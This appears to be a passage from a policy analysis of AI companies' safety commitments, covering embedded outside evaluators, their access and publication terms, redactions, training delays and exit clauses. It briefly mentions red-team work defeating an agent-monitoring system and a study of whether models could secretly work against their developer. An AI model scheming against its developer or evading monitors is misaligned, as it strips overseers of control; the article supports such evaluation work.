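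At least one company, xAI, ignored part of its framework. It promised to share its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role.

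Most of these pledges were too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies had kept them, and nobody had the access to check, so the pledges don't show that AI companies break clear promises.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access. Amodei wants them to check that a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. They could also tell rivals about a hidden model sooner.

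Continuing access matters because outside reviewers must leave much of the material unread on a short visit. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another organisation had only six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In a longer exercise, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, METR reported in October.

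The companies and evaluators disagreed about who would control the reports. In September Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

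Ten days later, Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other outside evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

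OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI show how much access can differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Meant to continue | Four months |
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
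| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to treat evaluators like colleagues | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material, model design | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| **Publication** | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

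Both evaluators can say publicly when a redaction has weakened a report. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but OpenAI's terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, stresses the lack of access to Slack and says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

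Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking that commitments are kept is the most important job an evaluator could have in an agreement between companies. Mowshowitz still considers the assessments valuable and the assessors credible.

Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, since Altman had already promised that access. Former employees may have a grievance, but the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published support Balesni's main point.

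### Who chooses the evaluator

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic requires its embedded evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR also keeps the team separate, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

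These are good protections, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not be invited back, and a rival can reasonably wonder whether that risk influenced the report. Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiner. A neutral body could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators from a list approved by all five companies.

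A METR report published on 5 November shows how redactions can limit what even a willing company discloses. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks under an arrangement that predated the embedded team. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, partly because AI was helping to build them. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, although it was unwelcome news for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

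But Anthropic also removed much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, since helping rivals go faster would make a race more dangerous. An agreement could let the evaluator tell rivals only that "Anthropic complied", for example, and keep the evidence confidential. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, which should be easier than trusting Anthropic.

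### Can outsiders confirm Anthropic's restraint?

Anthropic has put two restraints on itself that test what outsiders can confirm. It moved the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 or later. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models' capabilities, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

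Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January and might lengthen the 14 days over time.

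The technology blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences.

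The delay would be harder to confirm than the 14-day rule. The company's computing records would show when training started, but not when it would have started without the delay. A company could solve this by giving an evaluator its planned date before announcing any delay. The 14-day rule concerns only what the company does, so an evaluator could check which research projects used the new model and when.

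The exemption for safety work complicates that check. A project to make a model better at finding bugs in its own code could count as security work, but it could also help build the next model. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay lets an evaluator judge which work is exempt but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days. METR's team might be able to check them, since it can report on Anthropic's practices, but Anthropic would have to give it the records.

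The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic down only a little. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days, because staff can keep using the old model. It would lose 7.5 days by waiting 75 days, the middle of the range that Amodei wants the law to require. The short wait is still useful as a trial, because Anthropic can learn whether its staff can keep to the rule and an evaluator could practise checking it.

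### When a company may leave

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

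The argument fits the two-company game, where a company that holds back alone gets 0. But it also shows that a promise gives rivals little assurance if the company can rewrite it on its own. After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed a model, but it could now decide each time whether to hold back.

A company can also weaken a promise without many people noticing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, but its policy contained only part of the promised definition. Anthropic told Obsolete, for the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. The main list of changes on its website didn't mention the dropped promise, which readers could find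 only in a linked document.

An agreement between companies should therefore state how a member can leave. A clause that releases a company when a rival breaks the rules can make signing much safer. In the two-company game, a company without such a clause needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If the clause lets it detect a rival's racing and start racing too after a tenth of the period, it gets 0 for that tenth and 2 afterwards, or 1.8 on average. It then needs to be only about 17% sure that the rival will hold back.

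A clause that makes a company's commitment depend on its rivals can make an agreement meaningless if it is too loose. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June 2026 promise to slow down if its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional commitment is harder to dismiss on these grounds if it names the companies and who checks them.

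Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure the danger of their models relative to competitors' models, which could also weaken everyone's standards over time. If a rule allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than a rival's latest, the permitted risk would more than double after eight releases, even if every company complied.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had a more careful exit clause, which let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing them, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The main weakness was that OpenAI itself decided whether these conditions were met.

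A group of rivals could keep those conditions but let an independent panel decide. If OpenAI accused SpaceXAI of breaking a testing rule, the panel might have 14 days to examine the evaluator's evidence, while both companies kept following the rule. If the panel upheld the complaint, OpenAI could stop following the rule until SpaceXAI complied, but would still have to send incident warnings. A company that wanted to leave for any other reason would give 90 days' notice so that the others had time to respond.

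### Signs that an agreement is working or failing

- **Companies report their own failures.** The number of reports should rise at first. If nobody reports anything for a year while journalists keep finding incidents, the agreement is failing.
- **An evaluator criticises a company and keeps its access.** It is a bad sign if the company ends the contract soon afterwards or replaces the evaluator with a friendlier one.
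- **Somebody pays for a violation.** If proven violations cost nothing, as under early Responsible Care, companies have little reason to stop.
- **Companies announce changes to the rules before making them.** If outsiders have to compare old and new documents to find a missing promise, rivals should ask what else has changed.
- **Members rarely use a rival's conduct as an excuse.** One exception that a panel has approved is no cause for alarm, but several companies claiming exceptions in the same month probably means that the agreement is ending.
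- **A company keeps a promise when it is expensive.** The best evidence would be a developer that delayed a finished product under the agreement while a rival was about to launch a similar one.
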